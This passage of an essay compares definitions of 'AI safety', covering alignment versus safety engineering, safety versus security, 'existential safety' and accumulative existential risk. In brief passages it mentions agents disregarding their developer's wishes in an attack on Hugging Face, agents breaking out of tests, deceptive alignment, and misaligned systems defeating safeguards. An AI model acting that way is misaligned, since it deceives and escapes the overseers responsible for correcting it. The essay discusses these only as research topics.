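They don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. A broader definition encourages people to look for harms that a narrow analysis would miss, and it forces anyone who writes a safety case to say which harms the case covers. But it has caused quarrels. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The Semafor columnist Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety regulator also having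 to prevent discrimination and find work for people who had lost their jobs.

Albergotti's comparison is a good argument against making one regulator responsible for every problem. It is a weaker argument against a broad research field, because a field doesn't have to inspect anyone or issue fines. Medicine includes both surgery and psychiatry, and no single doctor has to practise both. Fearnley and Habli warn that the word "safety" will lose its practical use if everything becomes a safety issue, and ask researchers and officials to say explicitly what they mean by it.

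### Alignment is not the same as safety

Fox warned that medical software could work as intended and still be dangerous. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) similarly criticizes AI developers who treat alignment as safety. In engineering, a requirement describes what a system should do for the people it serves. Safety concerns the harm the system might do to others, including when it meets its requirements.

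Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user travelling at a legal speed brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a cyclist to reach the correct lane may violate the safety requirement.

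A defender of alignment can reply that the designers also wanted the cyclist to be safe, so the car wasn't aligned. Khlaaf answers that good intentions don't reveal the hazards. Someone still has to work out how the car might hurt people, how likely that is and how much risk is tolerable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) extends the point to society, arguing that successfully aligned systems can still cause harm through their interactions with people and institutions.

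This is a strong argument that alignment isn't enough for safety. But Khlaaf also says that alignment isn't part of safety at all, which is harder to accept. Brake design is safety work even though brakes alone don't make a car safe. In the attack on Hugging Face, the hazard was the agents' disregard for what OpenAI wanted. Research on preventing such disregard would count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, and a safety engineer would have reason to include the disregard in a hazard analysis.

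Khlaaf recommends assessing a system separately for each use. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is designed to work in. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. A model that transcribes speech may be good enough for a podcast but not for a hospital. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* mentions transcription tools that inserted imaginary treatments into patients' records. Khlaaf also wants assessors to ask how a system could leave its intended conditions, a useful question about agents that might break out of a test.

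Later criticism is more political. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established methods and terms with vague ones. They argue that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has helped justify military uses of AI that would fail ordinary safety standards. If they are right, attention to existential risk can lower the standards for smaller risks, though Amodei's reasons for slowing down show that this doesn't always happen.

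Engineers can also apply their methods to the problems that worry people who fear an AI takeover. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the safety cases that AI companies and their advisers have proposed, then works through an example using methods from safety assurance. One of the example's two hazardous events is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had feared that the Engineering Conception would let companies ignore harm from autonomous AI because traditional safety engineering has no equivalent. The example suggests that engineers can include such harm once somebody has described it. But the first descriptions came largely from philosophers and theorists, whose work the Engineering Conception would exclude.

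Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose a different boundary, based on intent. They use "safety" for unintended harm, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and "security" for deliberate attacks. They separate the two because each needs different tools. For example, a sender can detect whether noise has corrupted a message by adding a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

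Their example also shows why the boundary between safety and security is awkward for advanced AI. A misaligned system that tries to defeat its safeguards behaves like the attacker, although no person intended the harm. Lin and colleagues would classify this as a safety problem, but containing the system would require security methods. They would classify a terrorist's use of a model to design a virus as a security problem, so their definition would also separate risks that California's law treats together.

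### A separate name

One way to avoid the argument is to let "AI safety" cover every harm and give work on existential risk its own name. Critch and Krueger chose "existential safety". A separate name is useful mainly because "AI safety" alone can mislead people. A student who signs up for a course on it may expect self-driving cars and get superintelligence, or the other way round. If a foundation says it spent $50 million on AI safety, nobody can tell how much went to preventing extinction and how much to making chatbots more polite.

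The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and on which kinds of research could reduce the risk. Examples include finding properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe more or less likely, and ways to measure them. The definition also includes criticism of the field's current agenda, such as arguments that existing lists of technical problems are misguided.

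A field can have a separate name and still share problems with ordinary safety, and Critch and Krueger welcomed that overlap. In a 2020 post, Critch rated existing areas of AI research by how much they might help reduce existential risk. Under the broad definition alone, someone could have rated the same areas by their effect on all harms, and readers would not have known which areas mattered for extinction.

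Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object, because they argue against any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. They fear that its members would stop reading about bias and misinformation and miss ideas that also apply to larger dangers. This is a reasonable objection to separate conferences and closed networks, but not to a name, since cardiologists have a name for their work and still publish in general medical journals.

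The separate name also addresses a complaint from Bristow and colleagues, who point out that using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased police software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. With "existential safety" available as a term for extinction risk, nobody needs to restrict the word "safety" in this way.

### Can anyone draw the line?

Using a separate name assumes that people can distinguish existential risks from ordinary ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) doubts that the distinction is as clear as most writers suppose. In the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, as in the story of the paperclip factory. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

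She illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and people no longer trust them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems alone would end civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and false stories prevent people from agreeing on what has happened. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

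The scenario shows how research on privacy or misinformation could help prevent an existential catastrophe. The idea that such a catastrophe could happen slowly is older than her paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which also considers slow routes, notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper included a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values.

The weakest step is the last one. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which spread disruption around the world very quickly. But economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence of how disasters spread than of how they become permanent. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) insists, an existential argument has to explain why people's options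 would never return. It writes the probability of an existential outcome that follows from a catastrophe as

*p* × (1 − *Q*),

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that it doesn't become existential. If *p* is 20% and *Q* is 99%, the existential risk by this route is 0.2%. If *Q* is only 90%, the risk is 2%. Evidence that AI is making society more fragile may greatly increase *p* while revealing little about *Q*.

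Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, but she does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Without thresholds, researchers could claim that almost any project reduces existential risk, and the term would no longer help funders choose between projects. She wants researchers to build simulations and look for early warning signs, and this work might eventually identify some thresholds.

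In principle, outcomes can still be divided into those people can recover from and those they can't. Research projects are much harder to divide, since one study of misinformation might protect both an election and, through a long chain of events, civilisation. This is a serious problem for the Catastrophic Conception, which has to sort projects. If its supporters accept the accumulative hypothesis, they have to count as AI safety much of the research on surveillance, jobs and propaganda that they were supposed to exclude.

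People who study social harms shouldn't rely too much on this route into the field, though. A woman who loses a job because of biased software has a complaint whether or not the bias contributes to the fall of civilisation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from daily use can build up through repetition and feedback, and that they deserve attention before they produce an obvious crisis. This argument applies even if the harms never become existential.

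### What each definition would change

| What "AI safety" means | What it leaves out | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing any harm from AI | Legitimacy, justice for past victims, new benefits | Funders would compare bias, accidents and takeover by expected harm |
| Reducing catastrophic harm from future systems | Most work on bias, privacy and everyday accidents | Applicants would have to connect their work to future catastrophes |
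| Applying safety engineering to AI | Most philosophy and many policy proposals | Companies would have to assess the hazards of each use |
| Preventing harm to health, property and the environment | Injustice, mild distress, disempowerment without injury | Other bodies would handle discrimination |
| Preventing unintended harm | Deliberate attacks and misuse | Security would have its own budget and experts |
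| Reducing any harm, with "existential safety" as a named part | The same as the first definition | Funders could report spending on existential risk separately |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to share conferences and journals. People who study toxic language would follow research on how models work internally, and people who study deceptive AI would learn from research on misinformation. Funders would also accept proposals that don't mention catastrophe. This change would be easy to make, and researchers would no longer need to believe in catastrophic risk to fit in, the requirement that troubles Harding and Kirk-Giannini most.

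They also want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. A single team would share knowledge more easily, but its manager could also drop a subject more easily. The British institute, for example, stopped working on bias when the government changed its priorities. A company could instead widen its definition of safety and keep specialists in charge of their own subjects. According to *Whose Safety?*, NVIDIA does something like this. Its safety framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee.

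The case is strongest for the broad definition with a named part for existential safety. It includes both engineers and theorists, and it lets readers see which danger a project addresses. A funder could apply it by asking every applicant what harm the project would reduce, who would suffer that harm, and whether they could recover. Applicants who study hospital software and those who study superintelligence could all answer these questions without claiming to work on each other's problems.
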